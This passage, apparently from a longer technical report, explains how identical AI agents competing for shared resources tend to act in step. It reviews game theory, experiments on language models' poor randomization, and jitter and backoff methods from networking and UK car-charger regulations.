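Independent random choices keep the number of requests close to capacity when there are many agents. The standard deviation is √(C(1 − C/N)), which is 9.5 for the 100 places and 1,000 companies, so the number of requests usually falls between about 80 and 120. Identical deterministic agents would either all move or all stay. Small overloads are still common with random choices, since more than 100 agents move about 47% of the time. If each agent moved with probability 8% instead of 10%, this would happen only about 1% of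 the time, but 20 places would be empty on average. A site that crashes when overloaded needs that spare room, while one that only turns away the extra companies can run close to capacity.

Random choice does worse when the agents have to spread over many places. Polenakis and colleagues describe a version in which N customers choose among N restaurants in Kolkata, and a restaurant serves a meal only if exactly one customer arrives. When many customers choose at random, about 37% get a meal. Customers who learn from experience can raise that share to between 50 and 80%.

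### Whether an agent gains by deviating

An agent that requests with probability C/N holds back for the sake of the group, and whether this is also in its own interest depends on the payoffs. Suppose that having the place to itself is worth U to an agent, taking part in an overload costs it c, and staying away is worth nothing. If the other two agents each request with probability 1/3, an agent that requests gets the place alone 4/9 of the time and meets an overload 5/9 of the time. Its expected payoff is

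(4U − 5c) / 9

If c is less than 0.8U, this is positive, and the agent does best by requesting every time. If c is more than 0.8U, it does best by staying away. If c is exactly 0.8U, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, so the three random policies form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

Agents make more requests at equilibrium when they lose less from an overload. Setting the payoff from requesting equal to zero gives (1 − p)² = c/(U + c), so if agents lose nothing from an overload, they all request every time. The agents' own incentives do not lead them toward C/N.

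Even where C/N is an equilibrium, it can be a poor one. An agent is willing to randomize only if requesting and staying away are equally good, and staying away is worth nothing, so every agent's expected payoff is zero. If the place is worth $10 and an overload costs $8, the agents on average gain $4.44 per round from successful use and lose the same amount to overloads. Randomizing avoids the constant overload that identical agents would cause, but it leaves them no better off than if none of them had used the resource. Taking turns would give them $10 per round to share.

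### Language models competing for places

Mori and Johnson tested language models in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents competing for one or two places. The runs included 154 agents in total, counting each agent in each run separately. The prompt gave the number of agents, the capacity and the recent attendance, and most agents also received a personality, such as cautious or optimistic. An agent scored a point if it requested a place and there was no overload, or if it stayed away and there was an overload. Otherwise it lost a point.

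With four agents and two places, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Four agents that each flipped a fair coin, which is the C/N policy for this case, would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to similar reasoning, which they say synchronizes the agents, and more so in more capable models. But the overload rates alone don't show synchronization, because independent agents that request too often would produce the same rates. Four independent agents that each requested 74% of the time would also overload the system in 72.5% of rounds, and at 64% they would match the smaller models' overload rate.

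The scoring encouraged frequent requests, since an agent that made no request scored only if all three others did. In a single round, the mixed equilibrium under these rules has each agent requesting about 65% of the time, which overloads the system 57% of the time. The smaller models therefore caused overloads slightly less often than self-interested randomizers would, but both rates are much higher than the rate for coin flips. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their benchmark serves safety rather than the agents' scores. For three agents and one place, they calculate that requesting with probability 1/2 produces the most winners but overloads the system half the time.

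Groups of three agents with the same personality also competed for one place. Cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, agents that expected trends to continue in 81% and optimists in 89%. If each agent had decided independently at random, the system would have overloaded in 25.9% of rounds with a request probability of 1/3 (C/N, the number of places divided by the number of agents) and in 50% with a fair coin. In all these groups, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated with one another across rounds. The optimists requested the place about 90% of the time, so lowering that rate would reduce overloads more than making their choices more independent.

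The comparison of model sizes is weak evidence because group size, capacity, personality and the method of adding randomness varied between runs as well, and Mori and Johnson give no confidence intervals for the two overload rates. Two of their figures also cannot describe the same runs. Mori and Johnson sort the agents into three behavioral types. Of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with large models, 19 fall into a type whose members took part in an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average. But overloading two places takes at least three of the four agents, so with an overload rate of 72.5%, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds.

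The finding that none of the three types resembled the C/N policy is more robust. Nearly half the agents requested a place about 85% of the time and seldom succeeded. About a quarter requested one only 20% of the time and typically went more than 70 rounds in a row without a place. Mori and Johnson recommend using the language model to set the request probability and a simple random procedure to make each request.

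In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) then had seven agents, running a mix of six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, compete for one to six places. Each model predicted the next number of requests from the recent ones, and its prediction determined how likely its agent was to request a place. Agents that also learned from experience caused almost no overloads when there were places for more than about 60% of them, but they caused more overloads than the benchmark of identical agents when there were places for fewer than half. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should run identical cheap software, while seven cars sharing five chargers should run different models that learn.

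But Johnson calculated the overload rate for the identical agents in this comparison from seven independent coin flips with probability C/N, without running seven copies of a language model. The result therefore shows that well-calibrated coin flips beat a mixture of models when places are scarce, but not whether copies of one model would. In another calculation, identical agents that learned from experience did worst of all under scarcity.

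Johnson also reports that some agents scored very well while the system failed. When the resource had one place, the best group won about 84% of rounds even though the system was overloaded in more than 91%. But under the scoring rule, an agent wins an overloaded round by staying away, so most of these wins gave the agent no access to the resource.

### When identical agents learn

Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove in *The Symmetry Trap* (2026, at the machine-learning conference ICML) that learning can keep identical agents behaving alike, even when they repeatedly collide. The agents they study learn by gradient steps, meaning that each repeatedly adjusts its parameters in the direction that would most improve its payoff. Identical agents in a symmetric game make identical adjustments, so they never start to behave differently. In an anti-coordination game, they end up at the mixed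 equilibrium in which all use the same probabilities.

If one of the two robots goes left with probability p and the other with probability q, the chance that they choose different bays is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This chance changes at a rate of 1 − 2q as p rises, and at a rate of 1 − 2p as q rises. Each robot adjusts its own probability to increase the chance. If p and q start equal, so are these rates, and both probabilities move to one half, where the robots collide half the time. But if p is 0.51 and q is 0.49, the first robot gains by going left more often and the second by going right more often. The gap grows until they always choose different bays.

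In this example, any difference is enough. Karuturi and colleagues find that in their more general setting, the agents stay stuck unless their designs differ by more than a certain threshold, so operators who buy slightly different versions of one model might gain nothing. The researchers also report significant losses from using identical agents in experiments with simple learners, language models and simulated firms choosing how much to produce. The proof applies only loosely to language-model agents whose parameters stay fixed after deployment.

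A learning rule can also reward agents for being different. *The Clone Game* modifies Hedge, a standard learning rule, by adding a bonus for choices that are rare in the population. Across six simple games, the rate at which agents made the same choice fell from 0.569 to 0.430, and the agents kept 94% of the welfare they had under Hedge. The 6% loss is one of the few measured downsides of making agents less alike.

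### Paying language models to differ

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether language models give different answers from one another when offered a reward for doing so. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a color or a flower. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were offered a reward for matching a randomly chosen partner, and some were offered a reward for differing from one. The models were told about the rewards but did not receive any.

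| How often two partners gave the same answer | Any valid answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Copies of the same model agreed less than half as often when rewarded for differing, but still about seven times as often as people did. Using two different models removed most, but not all, of this excess. These figures are averages, and the models varied widely. When rewarded for differing, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time.

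The models generally understood the task, and their written reasoning shows that most looked for an obscure answer. But two copies that search in the same way can arrive at the same obscure answer. The models could also readily list many valid answers. Neither giving each copy a different person's profile nor using the highest temperature setting closed the gap between the models and people.

Having one of the two partners list its options and then choose from the list at random did work. That partner agreed with an ordinary copy only 4% of the time, the same rate as people. This fits a proof by Ballestero and colleagues about games that only reward differing from one partner. In such a game, an agent that chooses uniformly among n options avoids a match with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the partner does. With 12 options, that is 92%. An operator can therefore protect itself without anyone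 else's cooperation if its agent's choices really are random, but language models often fail to choose randomly without help.

The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Pairs of copies did better than the mixed equilibrium in most two-player games, including games that reward players for choosing differently. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2 and may have used these labels to take different roles. Several smaller open-weight models came close to the worst possible result in games that reward choosing differently. Most of the open-weight models also did worse than the equilibrium in congestion games with four to six agents. The researchers did not test the two stronger models in these larger groups because of cost.

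### Giving each agent its own number

After the two-road experiment, the same researchers tested larger groups of current models. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each have one job left to run and one chance to choose a server. Server A can take six jobs and server B can take two. A status report still lists A as out of service, but all the agents also see a record that A has just completed a job.

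| How the nine agents choose | Average jobs completed |
|---|---|
| All choose server A | 6 |
| Each chooses A with probability 81% (the mixed equilibrium) | 7.29 |
| Each chooses A with probability 74% (the best shared probability) | 7.40 |
| A dispatcher assigns the servers | 8 |

Copies of GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every valid request to server A and completed about six jobs. Copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but sent too many jobs to server B, and completed 4.88 jobs. Telling Luna and Haiku how many agents remained did not solve the problem.

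The researchers then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. When the nine agents received different numbers, Sol's average rose from 6.00 to 7.25 jobs and Gemini's from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine received the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.12. Sol tended to choose B when its number was high, so a shared high number sent most of the group to B. Luna and Haiku made almost no use of the numbers.

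An explicit rule worked for Haiku too. When instructed to choose B if the number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, groups of Haiku or Sol completed 7.46 jobs on average. A looser rule that covered only low numbers reduced Luna's average from 6.25 jobs to 5.25, because many of the agents that were free to choose also went to B. An operator who supplies random numbers therefore has to specify what the agent should do for every value.

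Crowding didn't stop any job from finishing if the agents had time for another attempt. With two rounds left, server A could take 12 jobs, enough for all nine even if every agent chose A both times.

An agent that joins the crowd on A in the last round has a 67% chance of completing its job, but it would be certain to complete it if it alone switched to B. Once all nine agents randomize at the equilibrium, each has an 81% chance, and none can improve on this by changing its behavior alone. A dispatcher who assigned the servers fairly would raise the chance to 89%. This gain of 8 percentage points from coordinating is far smaller than the gain with three agents and one place. The group does best when each agent chooses A with a probability of 74%, but an agent can then gain a little by choosing A more often. If all nine do so until they reach the equilibrium, the group loses about a tenth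 of a job on average.

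## Whether language models can randomize independently

An agent that should move to the backup site 10% of the time needs a way to choose at random. An ordinary program can do this with one line of code that calls a random number generator. A language model can also answer "move" or "wait" directly, but the randomness in how it picks its words usually doesn't produce the right mix of answers.

### Rate, independence and unpredictability

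A random choice should produce each outcome at the intended rate, be independent of other agents' choices, and be unpredictable. An agent's choices can have one of these properties without the others.

Suppose all 1,000 agents in the data center see the same incident number and move to the backup site if its last digit is 7. Each agent moves in one incident out of ten, which is the right rate, but all 1,000 move together. If each agent instead moves when the last digit of its company's customer number matches the last digit of the incident number, about 100 move each time, and the backup site can handle them. But anyone who knows the rule can predict which companies will move.

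Crowding depends on how often each agent picks an option and on whether the agents choose independently. Unpredictability also matters when someone, such as an opponent in rock-paper-scissors, could benefit from predicting the choice.

Independence is the hardest of these for an operator to check, because a company's own logs show only how often its own agent moves. In the example with the shared incident number, each of the thousand companies would find a rate of exactly 10%. Someone would have to compare the companies' logs to see that their agents move at the same time.

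### What temperature does

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores each possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random using those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, divides all the scores before the conversion. If token A scores d points more than token B, A is e^(d/T) times as likely to come next. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) describes temperature as a standard way to get varied answers from a model.

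If a model has only two options and A scores 2 points higher than B, it picks A 88% of the time at temperature 1 and 73% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of picking A approaches 100%.

Raising the temperature works when the gap between the options' log-probabilities is small. Jang, Kim and Lee asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between options with stated probabilities and found gaps of more than 14 points on some tasks (*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, 2026). With a gap of 14, option A is about 1.2 million times as likely as option B at temperature 1, and still about 1,100 times as likely at temperature 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows. A 70/30 split between A and B would require e^(14/T) = 7/3, or a temperature of about 17.

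High temperatures also degrade the rest of a model's text. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature of open-weight models as high as 10. The numbers the models produced still failed statistical tests of randomness, and the models often failed to answer in the requested format.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they answer. A higher temperature varies the wording of that reasoning, but differently worded reasoning can reach the same conclusion, and it may determine the choice well before the model writes its final "move" or "wait". Similarly, in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), raising the temperature of a model trained to write varied stories slightly increased the variety of names, style and tone, but hardly changed the variety of genres.

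The noise from temperature is normally separate for each call to the model, so agents don't share it. But it changes their decisions too rarely to keep them from acting alike. If two copies each independently answer "move" 99% of the time, they give the same answer 98% of the time.

Raising the temperature also adds noise where it is unwanted. When Yuan and colleagues raised it for their pairs of ball-collecting agents, the copies chose different balls more often, though not reliably. They also got worse at tasks that required both to choose the same ball.

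### Favorite numbers

Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for random numbers and coin flips, making 200 separate calls for each request at temperature 1. The model gave 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% when asked for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% when asked to flip a coin. When the researchers told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. Models from five other families also gave certain answers disproportionately often.

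GPT-4o answered A all 200 times when asked to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. When the researchers swapped the probabilities, it answered B. It understood the instruction well enough to find the likelier option, and it could describe the requested mixture almost perfectly when asked. But agents that each choose the likelier option will all make the same choice.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues compared raw and trained versions of three models on five tasks. On average, about 20% of the raw versions' answers would have had to change to give the requested mixture, compared with between 34 and 54% of the trained versions' answers.

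*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. When the 1,000 numbers for each distribution came from separate calls, ten models failed every test and the other passed one. The models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single reply, but the median model still passed only 7% of the tests and the best passed 40%. In a single reply, a model can balance later numbers against earlier ones. Separately deployed agents can't see each other's answers, so the results from separate calls are more relevant to them.

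In practice, a biased rate can mean that a model almost never picks one of its options. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models, in about a thousand separate calls, to inspect one of four servers at random with equal probability. Gemini 3 Flash inspected its least favored server 3.4% of the time instead of 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash inspected theirs about 0.1% of the time.

However, most models tested in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) chose four-digit PINs almost uniformly, perhaps because there are 10,000 to choose from. Such results can be fragile. In the same paper, Kimi-k2.5 spread its choices fairly evenly when asked in English for a number from −10 to 10, but gave the same answer every time when asked in Chinese.

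### Prompts that improve the rate

Several groups have tried to correct these biases without giving the model a random number generator. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string of characters and then calculate their choice from it. A model might add up the numerical codes of the characters, divide the sum by the number of options, and use the remainder to pick an option.

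This can work even if the string is not very random. Suppose there are two options and each character has a 60% chance of having an odd code. If the characters are independent, the chance that the sum of four codes is even is 50.08%. Each further character divides the remaining bias by five.

Misaki and Akiba tested the method with five models on five sets of probabilities, and it reduced the errors in 24 of the 25 cases. Two models that reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, came close to a real random number generator. In rock-paper-scissors, the method let a model roughly break even against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. It works less well with small models, which may get the arithmetic wrong, and with models that use only the first character.

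The strings can also repeat. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B kept starting its supposedly random strings with the same eight characters. The paper's method instead has the model write two strings and compare them position by position, recording a 1 where the first string has the higher character and a 0 otherwise. If both strings have the same bias, either is equally likely to have the higher character, so much of the bias cancels out. This method had the lowest error in 24 of 25 tests on five models.

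In *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), a program flips a fair coin and the model decides whether to accept each result. To get 30% heads, for instance, the model should accept every tail and three out of every seven heads. This method cut Llama 3.1's average error from about 20 percentage points to 6, while asking for longer reasoning gave no consistent improvement across models. But some of the method's randomness comes from outside the model, and a program that can flip a fair coin could just as easily flip one with a 30% chance of heads.

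These tests mostly measure how often a model gives each answer when it receives the same request many times. If the rate is right in such a test and each call is separate, agents that receive that request will also choose independently. But in real use, requests differ in their details. An agent can then have the right rate over many cases even though the details fully determine its choice in each one.

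### Four agents and a target of one third

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), who also ran the road and server experiments, tested for this problem in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. They put agents in groups of four, and each agent chose whether to participate in an unspecified activity. The agents could not communicate and did not know the group's size. The researchers told them in the prompt that the group's goal was to minimize (f − q)², where f is the share of agents that participate and q is a target, here 1/3. The prompt included no instruction to choose at random.

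The average of (f − q)² is the group's loss. To find what independent random choices would achieve, suppose each of n agents participates with probability p. The expected value of f is then p. One agent's choice, counted as 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p), so the average of n independent choices has variance p(1 − p)/n. The average squared distance from the target is this variance plus the squared distance between p and q:

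p(1 − p)/n + (p − q)²

With p = q = 1/3 and n = 4, the second term is zero and the loss is (2/9)/4, or 0.056. This is a baseline, and lower losses are possible. Independent agents could get 0.053 by participating slightly less often, and a dispatcher who always sent exactly one agent would get 0.007. If all four agents shared one draw, the loss would be 2/9, or 0.222, because the variance would no longer shrink as the group grew.

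The researchers varied one line of the prompt, which could contain an identifier, a string of 32 letters and digits like those software uses to label users, records and events. In some groups each agent had its own random identifier, and in others all four agents had the same one. In a third kind of group, the identifiers differed but were created in the same millisecond, in a common format that begins with the time of creation. Each condition had 64 groups per model.

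| What the agents saw | GPT-6 Sol: participation | GPT-6 Sol: loss | Gemini 3.8 Flash: participation | Gemini 3.8 Flash: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | 24% | 0.067 | 0% | 0.111 |
| A private random identifier each | 36% | 0.041 | 30% | 0.047 |
| One shared random identifier | 36% | 0.211 | 32% | 0.192 |
| Different identifiers with the same time stamp | 95% | 0.385 | 93% | 0.368 |
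| Independent draws, for comparison | 33% | 0.056 | 33% | 0.056 |

With private identifiers, both models did about as well as independent draws. With a shared identifier, the models participated at about the same rate as before, but all four agents made the same choice in 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's. Independent agents with the same participation rates would have all made the same choice in about a fifth of groups.

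This happened because the models used the identifier as a source of randomness without being told to. They read it as a number and participated if it was low enough. Over many random identifiers this gives about the right rate, but agents that see the same identifier make the same decision, as with the thousand agents that all used one incident number. Identifiers with the same time stamp differ only in their later digits, and their leading digits put them all near the bottom of the range, so nearly every agent participated.

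A shared identifier therefore leaves the rate nearly right but makes the agents' choices highly correlated. The researchers' breakdown of the loss implies a pairwise correlation of about 0.90 for Sol and 0.85 for Gemini, which makes four agents equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. With shared time stamps, by contrast, more than 95% of the loss came from the wrong rate.

GPT-6 Luna showed a weaker version of the effect, with all four agents agreeing in 33% of groups that shared an identifier. This dependence on the identifier seems to come from reasoning. In tests of single agents, choices depended on the identifier in all seven model settings with reasoning on. With reasoning off, Sol, Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 did not follow the numerical rules the researchers had identified. Models that reason well enough to look for randomness in the prompt may therefore be more exposed to this problem.

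Using different models may not make their choices independent. When Sol and the Gemini models were given the same identifier, they made the same choice 91 to 95% of the time, compared with the 53% expected from independent choices. Other models used different rules and agreed with Sol and the Gemini models less often. Ezaki and colleagues compared only single answers and did not test groups of mixed models.

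Without the identifiers, Gemini never participated. Summaries of its reasoning often included an argument that is correct for agents that can't randomize: identical agents with identical prompts will choose alike, so it is better for none to participate (a loss of 1/9) than for all to (a loss of 4/9).

### Telling the agents to randomize

The prompt never asked for random choices, so the models arguably did nothing wrong. Ezaki and colleagues therefore added a sentence telling each agent to participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others.

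Adding the sentence reduced the harm from sharing an identifier but did not eliminate it. Compared with private identifiers, a shared one raised the loss by 0.17 for both models without the sentence, and by 0.12 for Sol and 0.06 for Gemini with it. Even with the sentence, all four agents made the same choice in 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's, compared with the 18% and 40% expected if the agents had chosen independently. When the prompt had the new sentence but no identifier, Sol participated only 3% of the time and Gemini never did.

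The identifier's original label suggested that it belonged to the agent. Relabeling it as the identifier of a record made sharing it less harmful, although Sol's agents still all agreed in 59% of groups and Gemini's mostly stopped participating. Agents that saw both their own identifier and a shared record's identifier mainly used their own, which kept the loss close to the level with private identifiers. An operator could therefore get better results by giving each agent a private identifier, but would be relying on behavior that a change of wording or model could undo.

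Those habits are hard to predict. The researchers had expected Sol and Gemini to participate almost always if the identifiers were the numbers 1 to 4, since these are tiny compared with the usual ones. Instead, Sol participated 92% of the time as agent 1, 2% as agent 2, 100% as agent 3 and 34% as agent 4. Removing identifiers from a prompt doesn't guarantee independence either, because in other tests that had none, Sol's choices depended on the wording of an irrelevant Japanese subject line.

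These results come from groups of four agents making single decisions in artificial tasks, mostly with one wording of the prompt. The agents had no tools and no memory of earlier rounds, and only Sol and Gemini were told to randomize. The experiments show that shared details can make agents act together, but they don't measure how often this happens among deployed agents.

### Supplying the random number

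The same models did very well when the prompt gave each agent its own random number. In all 768 answers to the group task, Sol, Gemini and Luna participated exactly when the number was below 1/3. Ezaki and colleagues also gave four models a task that required selecting customer requests at random for human review, and none did this reliably without help. When the prompt included a random number but no instructions for using it, their answers matched the number in 383 of 384 cases. There is less evidence on rare choices, because only six numbers in a test with a 1% target corresponded to the rare option. All four models chose it every time.

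Gu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with other models. When given a random number between 0 and 1, all but the smallest Qwen3 models could use it to choose among ten digits evenly enough to pass a statistical test. The conversion is ordinary arithmetic, which these models can do.

Luna and Claude Haiku probably ignored their numbers in the earlier server experiment because they had no target to compare them with. When a prompt mentions a target of 1/3, it is fairly obvious that an agent should act if its number is below 1/3, but in the server task the agents would first have had to work out the right probability.

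Letting a model write its own code to draw the number doesn't guarantee independent draws. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python programs that called a standard random function, but the results kept repeating, apparently because the system started the generator from the same number on every run. Telling the models to start it from the current time helped, although some didn't always comply. Even then, calls made at almost the same moment, such as those from a thousand agents responding to the same timeout, could favor certain numbers.

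The operator should therefore generate the number in ordinary code outside the model, using the operating system's random source rather than the clock. The language model can still set the probability, as Mori and Johnson recommend. The code then compares the number with that probability and carries out the result, so the outcome doesn't depend on how the model interprets the number. This also takes much less computation than having a model write a program or do long arithmetic for every choice.

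Each agent needs to draw its own random number, and a new one for every decision. If the agents move to the backup site whenever their number is below 0.1, a company that drew 0.04 once and reused it would move in every incident, while one that reused 0.6 would never get a place there.

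## Random delays and varied thresholds

An agent can use a random number to decide when to act as well as whether to act. With jitter, each agent waits a random time before acting. A related method varies the threshold at which each machine reacts, so a small disturbance sets off only some of them.

### How a delay spreads the load

Machines can act at the same time without communicating if they respond to the same event or the same clock. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) gives examples of both. In an early version of the Sprite operating system, computers checked with a file server every 30 seconds. When the server came back after a failure, many of them ran their recovery procedures at the same time, which made recovery much slower. In another case, network traffic peaked every hour on the hour because several users fetched the latest weather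 map then.

If n agents each wait a random time of up to D seconds, an average of n/D act per second. Suppose the backup site can start ten moves per second. A thousand agents need a window of at least 100 seconds, and in practice a longer one, because random arrivals bunch together. With a 200-second window, five agents arrive per second on average, but more than ten arrive in about three of those seconds. With a 600-second window, the chance that more than ten arrive in any one second of the window is about one in a thousand.

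Spreading out the arrivals doesn't create more room. If the site can hold only 100 companies in total, it fills up once 100 have arrived, however slowly they come.

A delay can help more if the agents check the network again before acting. The stall in the data center lasts three seconds. With random waits of up to a minute, about 50 of the thousand agents finish waiting while the network is still down and move needlessly. The other 950 find that it has recovered and stay, so the site has spare capacity. With waits of up to ten seconds, about 300 agents would move and the site would overflow.

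### Backoff on the Ethernet

Choosing the right window requires a rough idea of how many machines will respond. Randomized exponential backoff avoids this by making machines wait longer each time they fail. Metcalfe and Boggs (1976), in *Ethernet*, describe how it worked on an experimental network at Xerox, where about 100 computers shared a kilometer of cable with no central controller. If two computers sent messages at the same time, neither message was readable. The procedure was as follows:

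1. A computer with a message to send waits until the cable is free, then starts sending.
2. If it detects a collision with another message, it stops immediately.
3. It waits a random time and tries again. After each further collision, the average wait doubles.
4. Once the message gets through, the computer goes back to the shortest average wait for its next message.

Suppose transmissions from two computers collide, and each computer retries in a randomly chosen time slot. They choose between two slots after the first collision, among four after the second and among eight after the third. The chance of another collision is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, so the chance that all three retries fail is 1/64. If they always chose between two slots, that chance would be 1/8. With fifty computers, almost all of the first few retries would fail, but each failure widens the range until there are enough slots.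 The computers don't need a count of the others waiting, because more computers cause more collisions, which widen the range further.

Backoff approximates the best policy, which is for each of Q waiting computers to send in any given slot with probability 1/Q. This is the C/N policy from the bar games, with one place in the bar. Exactly one computer then sends with probability (1 − 1/Q)^(Q − 1), which is 50% for two computers, 39% for ten and never less than about 37%.

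More than half the slots may therefore be wasted, but a slot on this network lasted only 16 millionths of a second. Metcalfe and Boggs's formula gives an average of 1.6 wasted slots before one of ten waiting computers gets through. A long, 4,096-bit message takes about 85 slots to send, so the cable carries useful data 98% of the time. With 48-bit messages, which take one slot, the figure falls to 39%.

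Backoff therefore wastes relatively little time when a failed attempt is much shorter than the work that follows a successful one. It would suit the thousand companies if the backup site could refuse a request in a fraction of a second, but not if each company had to copy its whole database before finding out that the site was full.

### Routers that fell into step

Floyd and Jacobson found that machines can also become synchronized without a common event. In 1988 they observed routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks, at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. Each router sent the others an update every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart, all the routers were sending their updates at the same time, although network designers usually assumed that the updates would stay spread out because the routers ran separately.

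The cause was that the routers' timers weakly affected one another. A router reset its timer only after it had processed its own update and any others that arrived in the meantime. Suppose each update takes 0.11 seconds to process. If router B's timer runs out while router A is still processing its own update, both routers have two updates to process. They finish together, 0.22 seconds after A began, and reset their timers at the same moment. The pair now has a slightly longer cycle than the other routers, so it drifts 0.11 seconds later each round until its updates overlap with a third router's. Larger groups drift faster and absorb the remaining routers more quickly.

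Random variations in the timers can split a group up again, but only if they are large enough. Floyd and Jacobson simulated 20 routers with a cycle of about two minutes and random variations of up to a tenth of a second either way. In one run, all 20 were sending together within about a day, while in another with the same settings they stayed apart.

Floyd and Jacobson estimate that, as routers are added, a network goes abruptly from almost never synchronized to almost always synchronized. This happens at about nine routers with variations of 0.11 seconds either way, and at about 22 with variations of 0.3 seconds. They caution that their model explains the sudden change but can't predict exactly where it occurs. If AI agents behave similarly, a test with a few agents could miss a problem that appears when slightly more are running.

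Floyd and Jacobson found that a random variation at least ten times the processing time breaks up groups quickly under a wide range of conditions. A simpler rule is to draw each interval at random from between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal one. For a 120-second cycle, this means waiting between 60 and 180 seconds, which leaves the average unchanged. Timers that ignore incoming messages would also prevent groups from forming, but routers that restarted together after a power failure would then stay synchronized.

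It is less clear how much harm the synchronization did. In 1992, at least 3% of test messages from Berkeley to Harvard and MIT were lost. The losses came every 90 seconds, when routers along the way stopped forwarding traffic while they processed updates. Floyd and Jacobson had no direct evidence that synchronization contributed to these losses.

### Britain's rule for car chargers

British law requires jitter in electric car chargers. In its impact assessment, the business department BEIS (2021) warned that large numbers of chargers might start or stop at once, for example after a price drop, and make the grid harder to balance. A typical home charger draws about 7 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them starting together would add 700 megawatts of demand almost instantly. If they started at random times over ten minutes, demand would still rise by 700 megawatts, but at about 1.2 megawatts per second,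 which would give power stations time to adjust.

Regulation 11 of the UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* sets a default random delay of up to 600 seconds whenever a charger would start charging or change its rate. The charger must determine a new delay each time, to the nearest second. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. The rule covers private chargers at homes and workplaces, except rapid ones of 50 kilowatts or more. It took effect on June 30, 2022, according to the UK Government's *Electric vehicle smart charging* page.

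The owner or user can override the delay. It also doesn't apply if the charger has already had an equivalent random delay, for instance in a price signal that came through a smart meter, or while the charger is helping to balance the grid through a service that needs a fast response.

The government gave its reasons in *Electric vehicle smart charging government response*, after a public consultation. Random delays had already worked in Britain's smart meters, and they would be particularly useful after a power outage, when many waiting cars could otherwise start charging at once. Many respondents supported the idea but worried about inconvenience, so the default delay is ten minutes and users can override it. The government expected that ten minutes might become too short as more people bought electric cars, but the maximum can be raised remotely, without replacing chargers.

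Under the same regulations, chargers come with a preset schedule that avoids weekday peak hours, including 4 to 10 p.m., though users can change it. Chargers left on this setting could all start at 10 p.m., and some respondents had warned that a fixed off-peak period would cause a second peak. The random delay spreads out their start times.

Drivers pay very little for this. The charger maker myenergi notes in *Smart charge point regulations explained* that a delayed stop can mean ten minutes of charging at the higher tariff. A 7-kilowatt charger uses about 1.2 kilowatt-hours in that time. At the prices in BEIS's assessment, 5 pence per kilowatt-hour off-peak and 17 pence on a standard tariff, the delay costs at most 14 pence extra, and 7 pence on average.

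The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024) examined how the rule worked in its first year. Manufacturers reported that only 28% of the charger models released in the second half of 2022 had all the required features apart from security. In the first three months of 2023, 94% of new and updated models did. Some manufacturers and energy companies told the evaluators that a delay suited to homes might not suit workplaces.

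The evaluators also called use of the delay "immature" and found that drivers were more likely to ignore the smart features than to override them. The delay is on by default, so it still applies when drivers ignore it. The evaluation didn't measure whether the delays made the grid more stable, so the case for them rests mainly on engineering arguments and experience with smart meters.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

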